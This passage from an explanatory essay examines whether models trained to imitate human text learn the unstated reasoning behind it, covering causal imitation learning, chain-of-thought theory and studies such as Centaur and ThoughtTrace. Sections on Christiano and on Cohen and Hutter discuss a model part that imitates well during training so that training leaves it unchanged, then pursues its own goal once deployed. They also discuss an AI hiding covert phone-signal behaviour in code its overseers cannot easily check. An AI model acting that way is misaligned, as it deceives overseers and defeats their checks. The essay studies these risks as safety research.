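This makes it hard to read item 32 as a simple limit on ability, though it fits Yudkowsky's exception for systems that figure people out. It also weakens the inference from "the thoughts are not in the dataset" to "a model cannot learn them".

Still, a model may not learn to infer a thought even when doing so would improve its predictions. If knowing a hidden thought let a model raise the probability it gives to one correct token in every thousand from 0.5 to 0.9, its average loss would fall by only about 0.0006, and the model may learn many easier improvements first. And if two thoughts lead people to write the same text in every situation the record covers, the record can't show which one they had.

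### How much depends on "entirely"

Item 32 is about systems trained *entirely* by imitation, but developers also use reinforcement learning on the strongest systems of 2026, so the abilities of these systems don't refute Yudkowsky's claim. They don't confirm it either. Developers may use reinforcement learning because it is a cheaper way to improve a model, whether or not imitation has reached a limit. A fair test would require spending as much on imitation alone.

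People could disagree about what counts as imitating human words, because the internet also contains tide tables, share prices and the output of computer programs. A model that learns from a tide table is learning about the sea, and the table doesn't leave out anyone's unexpressed reasoning.

Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave their personal views on the whole list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Item 32 was among those that divided them most, but they left only two comments on it. One person mostly agreed but called the item misleading, because typical plans for making AI safe don't assume that a model is imitating human *thought*. Another found it unclear and said that a lot depended on definitions. The team's one-sentence summary of the item leaves out "entirely" and "probably", and some of the eight rated the summaries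 instead of the original wording. Some of their disagreement may therefore be with a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made.

Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who proposed amplification, replied to Yudkowsky in the 2022 discussion. He accepted that an imitator could contain an optimiser but thought it mattered how the optimiser arose. A model might plan because it is copying people who plan, or it might copy people because doing so serves some goal of its own. Christiano expected most real systems to be messier than this, but he thought the language models of the time looked much more like the first kind. It was much easier to get a model to solve a problem by having it imitate a person solving it than by giving it a text that it could predict only by solving the problem. He said each stronger model for which this remained true would be weak evidence that the change Yudkowsky expected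 would come later, and he asked Yudkowsky for an argument about when it would come.

Christiano's distinction matters for safety because a model that copies people only as a means to another goal would stop copying them when something else served that goal better.

### Three meanings of "incomplete"

People who say that a model has learned an incomplete version of human judgement may mean that it is less able than a person. For example, if a surgeon taught an operation without mentioning when to stop, a model that learned from the lesson would give worse advice than the surgeon. Ordinary tests can find this sort of fault if the people who write them know the right answers. Yudkowsky's conclusion that imitation won't produce a powerful system is about ability.

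They may instead mean that the model reaches the right answer by a different route, as when two people multiply 17 by 24 in different ways. Testing its answers won't reveal the difference, which may be harmless. Yudkowsky expects the difference to be enormous, and in item 33 he calls AI thinking "utterly alien". One of the DeepMind researchers disagreed because they thought different learning systems probably arrive at many of the same concepts.

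Or they may mean that the model matches people only in familiar cases, where the record has plenty of examples. A test will catch this only if somebody thinks of an unfamiliar case where the model departs from people. Suppose an engineer trains a model to copy the moves of a fully trained AlphaZero. The copy may play excellent Go, but it won't have AlphaZero's method of improving by playing against itself. If someone changed the rules, AlphaZero could train again, while the copy would need new examples. Some researchers similarly object that copying what people have written doesn't reproduce the way people learn something new.

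A model that reaches its answers differently than people do may fail in unfamiliar cases where a person wouldn't, though it won't necessarily. Such failures are hard to predict for someone who knows only how people think.

### Why an inexact copy may not be trustworthy

Someone who only wants to win at Go needn't care whether a program plays as a person would, but the resemblance matters more when someone has to trust the program with something important. Yudkowsky explained why in a 2018 critique of Christiano's amplification proposal, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies. He wrote that an exact imitation of a person would be exactly as trustworthy as that person. He was willing to trust Christiano with "the keys to the universe" and expected to get them back.

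Reinforcement learning gives no such guarantee. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI must write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A developer can easily run the program and reward the AI if it solves the cube. It's much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals, so the developer has no simple way to reward the AI for only solving the cube. An exact imitation of an honest programmer avoids the problem, because the honest programmer wouldn't have put the signals in.

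If the imitation is inexact, the amount of protection left depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky thought that a copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points less clever would still be fairly safe. But if we know only that people can't tell the imitation from a human, we have no protection against faults people can't detect, which could include the phone signals.

So an imitator can be less able than the person it imitates and still be trustworthy, or seem to match the person and be untrustworthy. Unexpressed reasoning makes an imitator's trustworthiness harder to check. An honest programmer may never mention a dishonest shortcut in writing because it didn't occur to her to take it. The record then shows the programs she wrote, but not why she didn't write others.

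Rare faults are also hard to find by comparing an imitator with real people. Suppose an imitator gives a harmful message a one-in-a-million chance and otherwise matches a person perfectly. The probability it gives each ordinary message is then too low by one part in a million. Each check against what a real person wrote multiplies the odds that it is the faithful imitator by 0.999999. A million checks reduce those odds to about 37% of their starting value, and reducing them to a thousandth takes about seven million. In the arrangement Yudkowsky was criticising, each check would have required a person to think for a day. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method could need only a small, fixed number of checks for each bad imitator, though he called this a tricky mathematical problem.

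Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It would be easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, than one that plays so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. People are far cleverer than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate a person exactly would therefore probably have to be cleverer than the person, and developers would need a way to trust that AI before using it to make a trustworthy imitation.

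Christiano largely agreed. He said that perfect imitation would solve the problem of hidden extras, but that he didn't think it was plausible and his approach didn't rely on it. He expected imperfect imitations to make plenty of mistakes, and wanted to ensure that being less clever didn't make them less trustworthy. To do this, he proposed having a smarter system inspect a weaker one's reasoning to see whether an action had a harmful purpose. He also wanted ways to find the situations in which a system was most likely to behave badly, or to prove that it wouldn't. He called both problems hard, and said he would largely give up hope for his approach if someone convinced him that either was impossible.

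Developers could tolerate large gaps in the record if Christiano's methods worked, because their trust would come from inspecting the model. Otherwise, it matters a great deal which parts of a person's judgement the model failed to learn.

### Whether an imitator that models people is dangerous

If a model does become good enough to work out the people behind the words, Yudkowsky expects it to be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2025) disagree in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do both.

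Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view, two of them from Yudkowsky. In 2008 he argued that very good prediction requires choices about what to attend to and think about, that some part of the model must make those choices with the goal of predicting accurately, and that for most goals it helps to control the world's resources first. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would need some idea of what its choices lead to. Until now its choices have had no visible effect beyond the computation that produces the next prediction. The simplest account of their consequences therefore ends with that computation, and nothing in its experience would favour a more complicated account in which they affect the whole planet. The model does need to know a lot about the planet to predict people, but that is different from knowing what would happen there if it chose differently.

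Yudkowsky's other argument, from 2023, is that a model that can simulate a person making plans must contain a planner, which might then find that controlling people is the best way to achieve its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan rather lazily, so a model of people doesn't need a planner that searches for the best possible plan. A planner also only produces a plan. If the model simulates someone planning to order computer parts by email, no email is sent unless something outside the simulation sends it.

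Cohen and Hutter also discuss an argument, adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, that is closely related to the problem of a model being right only in familiar cases. A part of the model with its own goal might imitate people well throughout training, so that training doesn't change it, and then pursue the goal once people start using the model. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this part would only approve the output of the part that does the imitating. They write that a rock could do that job, so training should replace this part with something simpler or put it to better use. They admit that their answer depends on how developers build the model and isn't conclusive.

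The basic argument assumes that the imitator is accurate in the situations that matter. Training corrects a model's departures from human behaviour only on the training examples, so anyone who expects imitators to be right only in familiar cases can reject this assumption. The historical evidence also comes from people working at human speed. Thousands of accurate imitations working together, each much faster than a person, might do what no person has done, even if each behaved just as a human would in its place. Their behaviour might still be humane, but we couldn't infer this just from the fact that nobody has yet taken over the world.

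One participant in the 2022 discussion gave a reason to expect that an imitator would still contain goal-directed parts. A full description of a human brain is extremely long. If training favours short programs, it may instead produce a shorter one that works out how brains behave from other facts about the world, such as how they evolved. The participant argued that anything able to reason this well would have to be an agent with goals. This last step relies on a theory of learning that few people have tested against real models. Another participant objected that a trained model has little time to compute each answer, which favours fast programs over merely short ones.

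Cohen and Hutter apply their conclusion only to imitation. They think that AI trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term could well cause human extinction, because it is trained to be competent rather than to resemble people. Developers train the strongest current systems with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so showing that pure imitators are safe would not show that these systems are safe.

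## What goes wrong when the record omits facts or steps

A record can omit a fact the expert relied on or a step in the expert's reasoning. A model may have no way to work out a missing fact. It can often work out a missing step from the text it already has, but it must do so before it writes the next token.

### The doctor's unrecorded sign

Suppose a doctor notices a sign that 30% of her patients have, such as a faint smell on the breath. She gives drug A to those who have it and drug B to the rest. This is always the right choice, but she never writes the sign down. If nothing else in her notes indicates it, a model trained on them cannot distinguish the two groups of patients. It predicts her prescriptions best by assigning a probability of 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B for every patient.

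If the model prescribes according to these probabilities, it gives A to a random 30% of patients. It is right when a patient has the sign and gets A, or lacks the sign and gets B, which happens for 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of patients. The doctor also gives A to 30%, so someone who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong.

More notes of the same kind would let the model estimate the 30% more precisely, but it would still be right only 58% of the time. Giving everyone B would be right for 70% of patients, so a perfect copy of the record does worse here than a crude rule. Recording another observation would help more. If the notes included a blood test that gave the right answer for 90% of patients with the sign and 90% of those without it, a perfect copy would be right about 83% of the time.

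### When imitation works despite a hidden cause

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a similar example about drivers filmed by drones. The drones record each car's speed and position but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind can see. In a simplified version where every variable has two values, the driver always does the right thing, but a perfect copy of his recorded behaviour does so only half the time.

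Zhang and colleagues also prove that copying works if the imitator can observe everything the expert's action depended on. It can also work when some of those causes are hidden, as long as they are connected to the outcome only through the action, once we account for what the imitator can observe. For example, suppose the doctor had two equally good drugs and used whichever was nearer on the shelf. A model with no information about the shelf would often pick a different drug, but its patients would do just as well.

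When this condition fails, imitation is sometimes still possible using the numbers in the record. The action may affect the outcome only through something recorded later, such as blood pressure. If the imitator can calculate how each action changes that measurement, it can choose actions that produce the same range of measurements as the expert's did.

These methods need a diagram of which variables affect which, including the hidden ones. Such a diagram is hard to draw for ordinary text, because nobody has a list of everything the writers knew.

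An imitator can also do worse by using more of the record. In one of their tests, the record included when a car on the left braked, which depended partly on the weather. The expert's speed did not depend on the weather, but the speed of an imitator that reacted to the other car's braking did. Its results differed clearly from the expert's, while those of an imitator that ignored the car on the left matched them almost exactly.

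More recent work extends these ideas to longer tasks. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, found that every method that ignored hidden causes failed to learn meaningful behaviour on their tests, while their own methods sometimes outperformed the expert. They tested only tasks with hidden causes, so their results don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, also allow for noise that neither the expert nor the imitator can see. They use earlier parts of each demonstration to separate the effects of this noise from the effects of what the expert saw.

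### When a model treats its own guess as evidence

The doctor's model makes a further error if it keeps writing. Suppose it has just prescribed A at random. In the doctor's notes, every patient who got A had the sign, and what she wrote next suited such a patient. The model therefore continues as if this patient certainly has the sign, although the probability is still only 30%.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on the expert's choices opens a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize.

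Let θ stand for the hidden fact and a for the action. When a model predicts what an expert will do, the expert's action is good evidence of what the expert knew:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ)

But if the model chose the action without knowing θ, the choice is not evidence about θ. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, written do(a), which means ignoring whatever would normally have caused the action. The probability of θ then stays at P(θ) until the model observes a result, o:

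P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

Without the factor P(a | θ), the model learns from the result of its action but not from having taken it.

Suppose the right drug helps 80% of patients and the wrong drug helps 20%, and the model prescribes A but the patient does not improve. Without the remedy, the model still puts the probability that the patient has the sign at 100%, because nobody without the sign ever got A in the record. With the remedy, that probability starts at 30% and falls to about 10% after A fails, so the model would probably switch to B. Its first prescription is still right only 58% of the time, but it can now correct a wrong one.

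Ortega and colleagues also simulated a model imitating an expert who plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best but doesn't tell the model, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Without the remedy, the model got stuck on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of these, it chose the same machine in 19 of 20 rounds, though it won only five times. With the remedy, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

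Three runs don't prove much, but the arithmetic explains the result. Without the remedy, each time the model plays a machine, it multiplies its odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other given machine, by six (0.6 / 0.1). A loss divides those odds by only three (0.75 / 0.25), so they double each time the model plays the machine and loses.

Language models could make the same mistake, because they predict each token from text that includes the tokens they have already written. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". It then continues from a text that names Maxwell as the author. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often real models do this. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the text makes the hidden fact clear, but more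 when the text is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information.

Ortega and colleagues write that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions." To train a model to treat its actions as interventions, they let it act and then have the expert, who knows the hidden fact, say what he would have done at that point. The model learns from his answer but continues from its own action. The expert must therefore be available during training. A fixed set of demonstrations, however large, is not enough in general without added assumptions about the hidden fact. The doctor's notes, for instance, include no patient who got the wrong drug, so they can't show what she would do after a wrong guess.

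Reinforcement learning may supply some of the missing feedback, since the score can penalise a model for sticking with a bad guess.

### When the record shows the fact but not that it mattered

Sometimes the record contains the fact the expert used along with others he didn't use, but doesn't show which one he used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of an imaginary driver who brakes for a pedestrian, which turns on a light on the dashboard. A model trained on images that include the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking well, but on the road it doesn't brake for the pedestrian, because the light stays off until it brakes.

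De Haan and colleagues cite a simulated driving experiment in which a model that saw where the car had recently been predicted held-out human driving better than a model that didn't, but averaged 6.5 collisions compared with the other model's 3.4. In their own tests, they displayed the player's previous action on the screen in several Atari games and made similar changes to two simple control tasks. The models given this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or failed completely. More data can therefore fix causal confusion in some tasks, but not reliably, and accuracy on held-out demonstrations doesn't show whether it has worked.

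Interaction was more effective. De Haan and colleagues trained a model that could use any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the task to see which scored best. In the two control tasks, this identified the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of attempts. Asking the expert what to do when different subsets led to different actions also helped in those tasks, but not in the Atari games.

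Another solution is to record more about the expert. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where people looked during a task to reduce causal confusion. This captures something about their reasoning without their having to put it into words. A driver could also say "I braked for the pedestrian", which would help if it were true. But the experiments with stockings and word pairs suggest that people's explanations can be wrong.

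The same problem can arise when a model learns from human judgments instead of demonstrations. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robot experiments in which people compared pairs of behaviours and a model learned from their preferences. Even with large numbers of comparisons, the model could learn the wrong basis for those preferences.

### A step the model must compute itself

A textbook could say that 47 × 86 = 4042, or that 47 × 86 = 3760 + 282 = 4042. Unlike the doctor's sign, the extra step adds no information about the world, since anyone who can multiply could work it out from the question.

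But suppose a model writes one digit at a time and has learned to skip the step. The first digit it writes after the equals sign has to be 4. That digit is 4 rather than 3 only because 3760 and 282 add up to more than 4000, so the model has to do much of the calculation before it writes anything. If it writes the step out, it can work out 3760, then 282, and add two numbers already in the text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A harder multiplication doesn't get more layers, but each written step gives the model another pass through them, and it can use the results of earlier passes.

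Writing out steps can also reduce how much a model has to store. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that long multiplication needs only single-digit products, shifts by powers of ten, and addition. The memory needed for these operations stays essentially constant as the numbers get longer, while the memory needed to answer directly grows with the square of the number of digits.

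### What theory proves about written steps

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs about what transformers can compute. Many compare a transformer to a circuit of simple logic gates. If a transformer's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of its input, a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce everything it does before it writes a token. The problems such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

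Most theorists believe that some fairly simple problems lie outside TC⁰. One is finding the order of five cups after a long series of shuffles. A model that writes down the order after each shuffle only has to apply one shuffle at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that a transformer that writes T intermediate steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can.

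Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it writes before answering. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve problems like the one with the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial in the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, the transformer imitates a simple computer by writing a record of the computer's operations. To find what is stored at a location in the computer's memory, it looks up the last entry for that location.

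The proof that steps are enough assumes an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of the text. The claim that they are necessary depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The results also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't imply that a model needs steps for 47 × 86, since it could memorise all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers.

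The proofs also don't show that the steps have to be ones a person would write, or that a model has to write them at all. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that run the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. If such a transformer repeats its layers as many times as another model writes steps, it can do the same deterministic computations, but nobody can read its steps.

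*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that multiplying numbers of any length is a problem in TC⁰, so a transformer might be able to do it without written steps. Trained transformers still have difficulty multiplying. Theory of this kind addresses whether suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

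Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. A model that saw only questions and answers got fewer than 1% right. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the middle ones, which depend on more of the digits in the question. A larger model did no better. The researchers showed another model, no bigger than the first, the intermediate steps early in training, then removed them a few at a time. By the end, it got every answer right without writing any steps.

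The first model was therefore big enough for the task but hadn't learned how to do it. Bai and colleagues also got perfect results without written steps by training a model to predict the running total internally as well as the answer. They mention that a two-billion-parameter model reached 95% accuracy after further training, so size may help more than their comparison suggests.

A record doesn't need to contain every step. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to say whether a string of up to 500 ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. The full solution updates the answer after each digit, but the models still succeeded when the solutions gave only about every third step. Filler text in place of the steps helped much less, even in large amounts.

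More data can supply a missing step if some of the new data includes it. One textbook that spells out long multiplication can make up for a thousand that don't. Reinforcement learning can also help, but only if the model gets the right answer often enough for the score to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

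## How closely models trained on human records match human judgement

Many human judgements, unlike multiplications, have no agreed right answer against which to check whether a missing step has made a model worse. Researchers instead compare what the model does with what people do. The result can depend on whether they compare it with a group's average, one particular person, or the process people use. For example, the model trained on the doctor's notes prescribed each drug as often as she did, but often to the wrong patients.

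### Predicting choices in experiments

The best-known test of this kind is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built a dataset called Psych-101 by rewriting the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices, as ordinary text. In a typical transcript, a participant picks one of two slot machines, learns what it paid, and picks again. The transcript includes the instructions, what the participant saw and chose, and the result, but not what the participant was thinking.

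Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They left these parameters unchanged and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The loss counted only the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict choices and not the wording of the instructions.

Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest, as well as on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average loss per response, where lower is better. A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and a loss of 0.58 to about 56%.

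| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar experiment with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice of three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

With new participants, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The logic problems were the most unfamiliar of these tests, because Binz and colleagues had kept all logical reasoning out of Psych-101. The extra training still helped, but only raised the probability the model typically gave to a participant's answer from about 15% to about 19%.

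These scores measure agreement with individuals in a limited sense, because Centaur's only information about each person is their earlier choices in the same session. From those choices, it can detect that someone rarely switches machines and predict their next choice accordingly.

### Predicting a choice and making one

A model can predict someone's next choice well and still behave differently from them when it makes all the choices itself. Suppose a person plays one of two slot machines for 50 rounds, notices that the other now pays better, and plays that one for another 50. A program that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice will be wrong only once, when the person switches, but if it plays by itself, it will never change machines.

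Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on predicting another player's choices and on playing by itself. In their first task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the other player's choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama. In some runs it chose the same machine throughout, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The other player was a simple learning program, so this task didn't compare Centaur with people directly.

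The second task did use human data. Participants chose freely between two machines, either once or six times. People explore more when they have six choices, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the task itself, it did not explore more when it had six. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on the same task and reported that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The similar earnings are compatible with Namazova and colleagues' results, since different ways of playing can earn the same amount, but the two claims about exploration are harder to reconcile.

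The third task, a card-sorting test, was not in Psych-101. Players must work out an unstated rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, and a specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people and playing like them.

Some of this may be the self-delusion Ortega and colleagues described, with Centaur treating its own earlier choices as if a person had made them for a reason. Namazova and colleagues did not test this explanation.

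### Whether Centaur takes shortcuts

People's choices follow patterns that have little to do with the task, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models came from such patterns. When they removed the task description, Centaur still beat those models, but when they removed people's earlier choices, it did worse than those models in some tasks.

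Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur further on the four tasks where it had done best. It still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when given no instructions, and on two when given only the list of choices. When Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, Centaur kept predicting the participants' choices, again better than the specialised models on all four tasks. They concluded that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand instructions.

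The test with the letter J is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant will do, and the rest of the transcript showed that the participant wasn't always choosing J. A psychologist predicting that participant's next choice would also ignore the instruction to always choose J. Centaur also did worse in all three altered conditions than with the original text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

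In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then replaced the details of what participants saw and what feedback they got with generic placeholders, leaving their choices in place. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and pushed them below chance. If the models had relied only on earlier choices, the replacement would have made little difference.

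This shows that the models use the details, but not that a model needs them to score well. A score below chance means the models made confident wrong predictions, probably because the altered text was unlike anything in their training. A model trained on choices alone might do much better than these models did. Oh and Gobet also tested their own models rather than the original Centaur.

The Centaur team doesn't seem to have answered these criticisms in detail. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that the team had not responded to its questions about Liu and Ding's study before the article was published. When the Nature paper came out, Binz said other researchers needed to validate the model, according to Whalen's *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*.

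Oh and Gobet's other results suggest that an experiment's familiarity to the model matters more than the argument over shortcuts. On new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion, and all fourteen models beat the best model that had not trained on Psych-101. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, only three of the fourteen did, and size helped much more. So a model can predict people very well in familiar experiments but be of little use in others, and this can't be seen from its score on the familiar ones.

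### Human answers without human limits

Even a model that correctly predicts every choice people make may not reach those choices as a person does. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, objected that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human thought and behaves implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways. People can usually recall about seven digits in a test of short-term memory. In Bowers and colleagues' test, Centaur could recall up to 256, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*.

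This is unsurprising because a transformer can look back at every digit in the text. To forget like a person, it would have to learn when people forget and then ignore information it still has. Psych-101 includes memory experiments, but these evidently did not teach Centaur a general limit on memory.

Binz and colleagues found that training Centaur on Psych-101 made it easier to predict participants' brain activity from the model's internal state, although the training used no brain data. This is some evidence about what happens inside the model, but two systems can carry related information and process it differently. For example, a clock and a sundial both track the position of the sun, so someone could predict either one's reading from the other's, even though they work differently.

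Other critics say Centaur isn't a theory of thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) points out that all 160 experiments give Centaur the same task of continuing a piece of text. But what many of the participants did could similarly be described as reading text on a screen and pressing keys, so this kind of description may be too coarse to distinguish a general mind from a text predictor.

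Oh and Gobet accept that such models explain nothing about how people choose, but think the models can show how much of people's behaviour is predictable. Psychologists could then measure how far a theory that explains those choices falls short of that limit. But a model can only show how much is predictable from the record it was trained on. If two participants see the same things and make the same choices, then choose differently because of something they were thinking, no model trained on Psych-101 can predict which participant will make which choice. Adding a record of their thoughts might make more of their behaviour predictable.

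### What people's thoughts add

For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks and to note why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The chatbot never saw these notes. The conference abstract lists 2,206 conversations and 10,556 thoughts, and the full paper gives slightly lower numbers.

In one conversation, a user asks for help preparing for a trip. The notes show that the user is anxious and has little experience travelling abroad. The chatbot sends a standard checklist, which the user privately finds generic because it ignores the conference the trip is for. In the next message, the user just asks for a more structured breakdown, without complaining.

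Jin and colleagues asked three models to predict users' next messages, first from the conversation alone and then from the conversation plus the notes. Another model rated from 0 to 100 how close in meaning each prediction was to the real message.

| | Conversation only | With the user's thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 22.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 | 35.5 |
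| Average | 21.6 | 30.6 |

All three models improved without further training, so the notes evidently contained useful information that the models had not inferred from the conversation. In a separate test that supports this, the models' guesses at users' thoughts scored 2.93 out of 5 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, where 2 means minimal overlap with the real thought and 3 means partial overlap. Several thoughts can fit the same conversation, so a more capable model would not necessarily identify the one the user had.

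The size of the improvement is less certain. Participants could add notes at any time, even after the task had ended, so they may have written some notes after sending the next message, and these could have revealed what that message said. The average score of 30.6 is also still low, which means that most of what people wrote next could not be predicted even with the notes, though no one knows how high a score is possible.

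Jin and colleagues also used the thoughts to train a small model. They found replies that users disliked, had the model rewrite them to address the complaint, and trained it to prefer the rewrites. On a standard instruction-following test, the model won 48.1% of comparisons after training on complaints from the private notes and 43.6% after training on complaints from the messages. Users complained in their notes about twice as often as in their messages, so the version trained on notes may have done better because it had more examples.

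The notes contain only thoughts that people could put into words, so they recover unsaid reasoning but not unreportable reasoning. Jin and colleagues add that people may form clearer preferences when they know they will have to explain themselves. Some of the reasons they give may also be wrong, as they were for Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, but a wrong reason can still help a model predict what someone writes next. A user who believes he disliked a reply for its length will probably ask for a shorter one, even if he actually disliked its tone.

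### Moral judgement, taste and individual opinions

Models can appear to match average human judgement closely. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between people's average moral ratings of 464 scenarios and the ratings given by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Sarah Schröder and colleagues (2025) tested how well models agree with people in unfamiliar cases. They took moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a word or two to alter the meaning substantially. For example, cutting off an old man's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him. People changed their ratings much more than the models did, and even Centaur, which was trained on human choices, had this problem. The models had apparently learned what people say about sentences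 that look a certain way, which is usually enough because sentences that look alike usually mean similar things.

An average can also hide disagreement. If half of a group rates an action 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5, a model that answers 3 matches the average but not the rating any person gave.

To match individuals, a model needs to know something about them. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who interviewed over 1,000 people and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a social survey as that person. The models matched people's answers nearly as well as people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. This is a sensible standard because a model can't be expected to predict people's answers better than they can repeat them. The result suggests that a long conversation reveals a good deal about someone's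 opinions. But the survey covered views that people can state, so the study provides little evidence about judgements they can't explain.

Taste is a better test of whether models can learn judgements that people can't easily explain. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) assembled 4,729 judgements about which of two pieces of writing was better. General-purpose language models of the time agreed with these judgements barely more often than chance, while models trained specifically on such judgements reached 74% agreement. Most readers would struggle to say exactly what makes one paragraph better than another, but the trained models learned some of this from the recorded choices alone.

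Experiments like those in Psych-101 are a poor guide to professional judgement. Choosing between slot machines does not require years of practice, and a participant has much less reasoning to leave out than a surgeon deciding when to stop an operation.

### When writing out the reasoning makes things worse

If a model judges as people do, reasoning in words might make it perform worse on the same tasks. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, using six kinds of task in which verbal thinking or deliberation makes people perform worse. They compared models that answered directly with models that wrote a chain of thought first.

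Three of the tasks also got harder for the models:

- In the first, the model sees strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules, and has to say whether new strings follow them too. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering directly.
- The second is to recognise a face among similar ones, a version of the task behind verbal overshadowing in people. All the models tested did worse with a chain of thought.
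- In the third, the model learns labels for a set of objects, most of which follow a simple rule that has some exceptions. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o needed about four times as many passes through the set to learn them, apparently because it kept looking for a rule.

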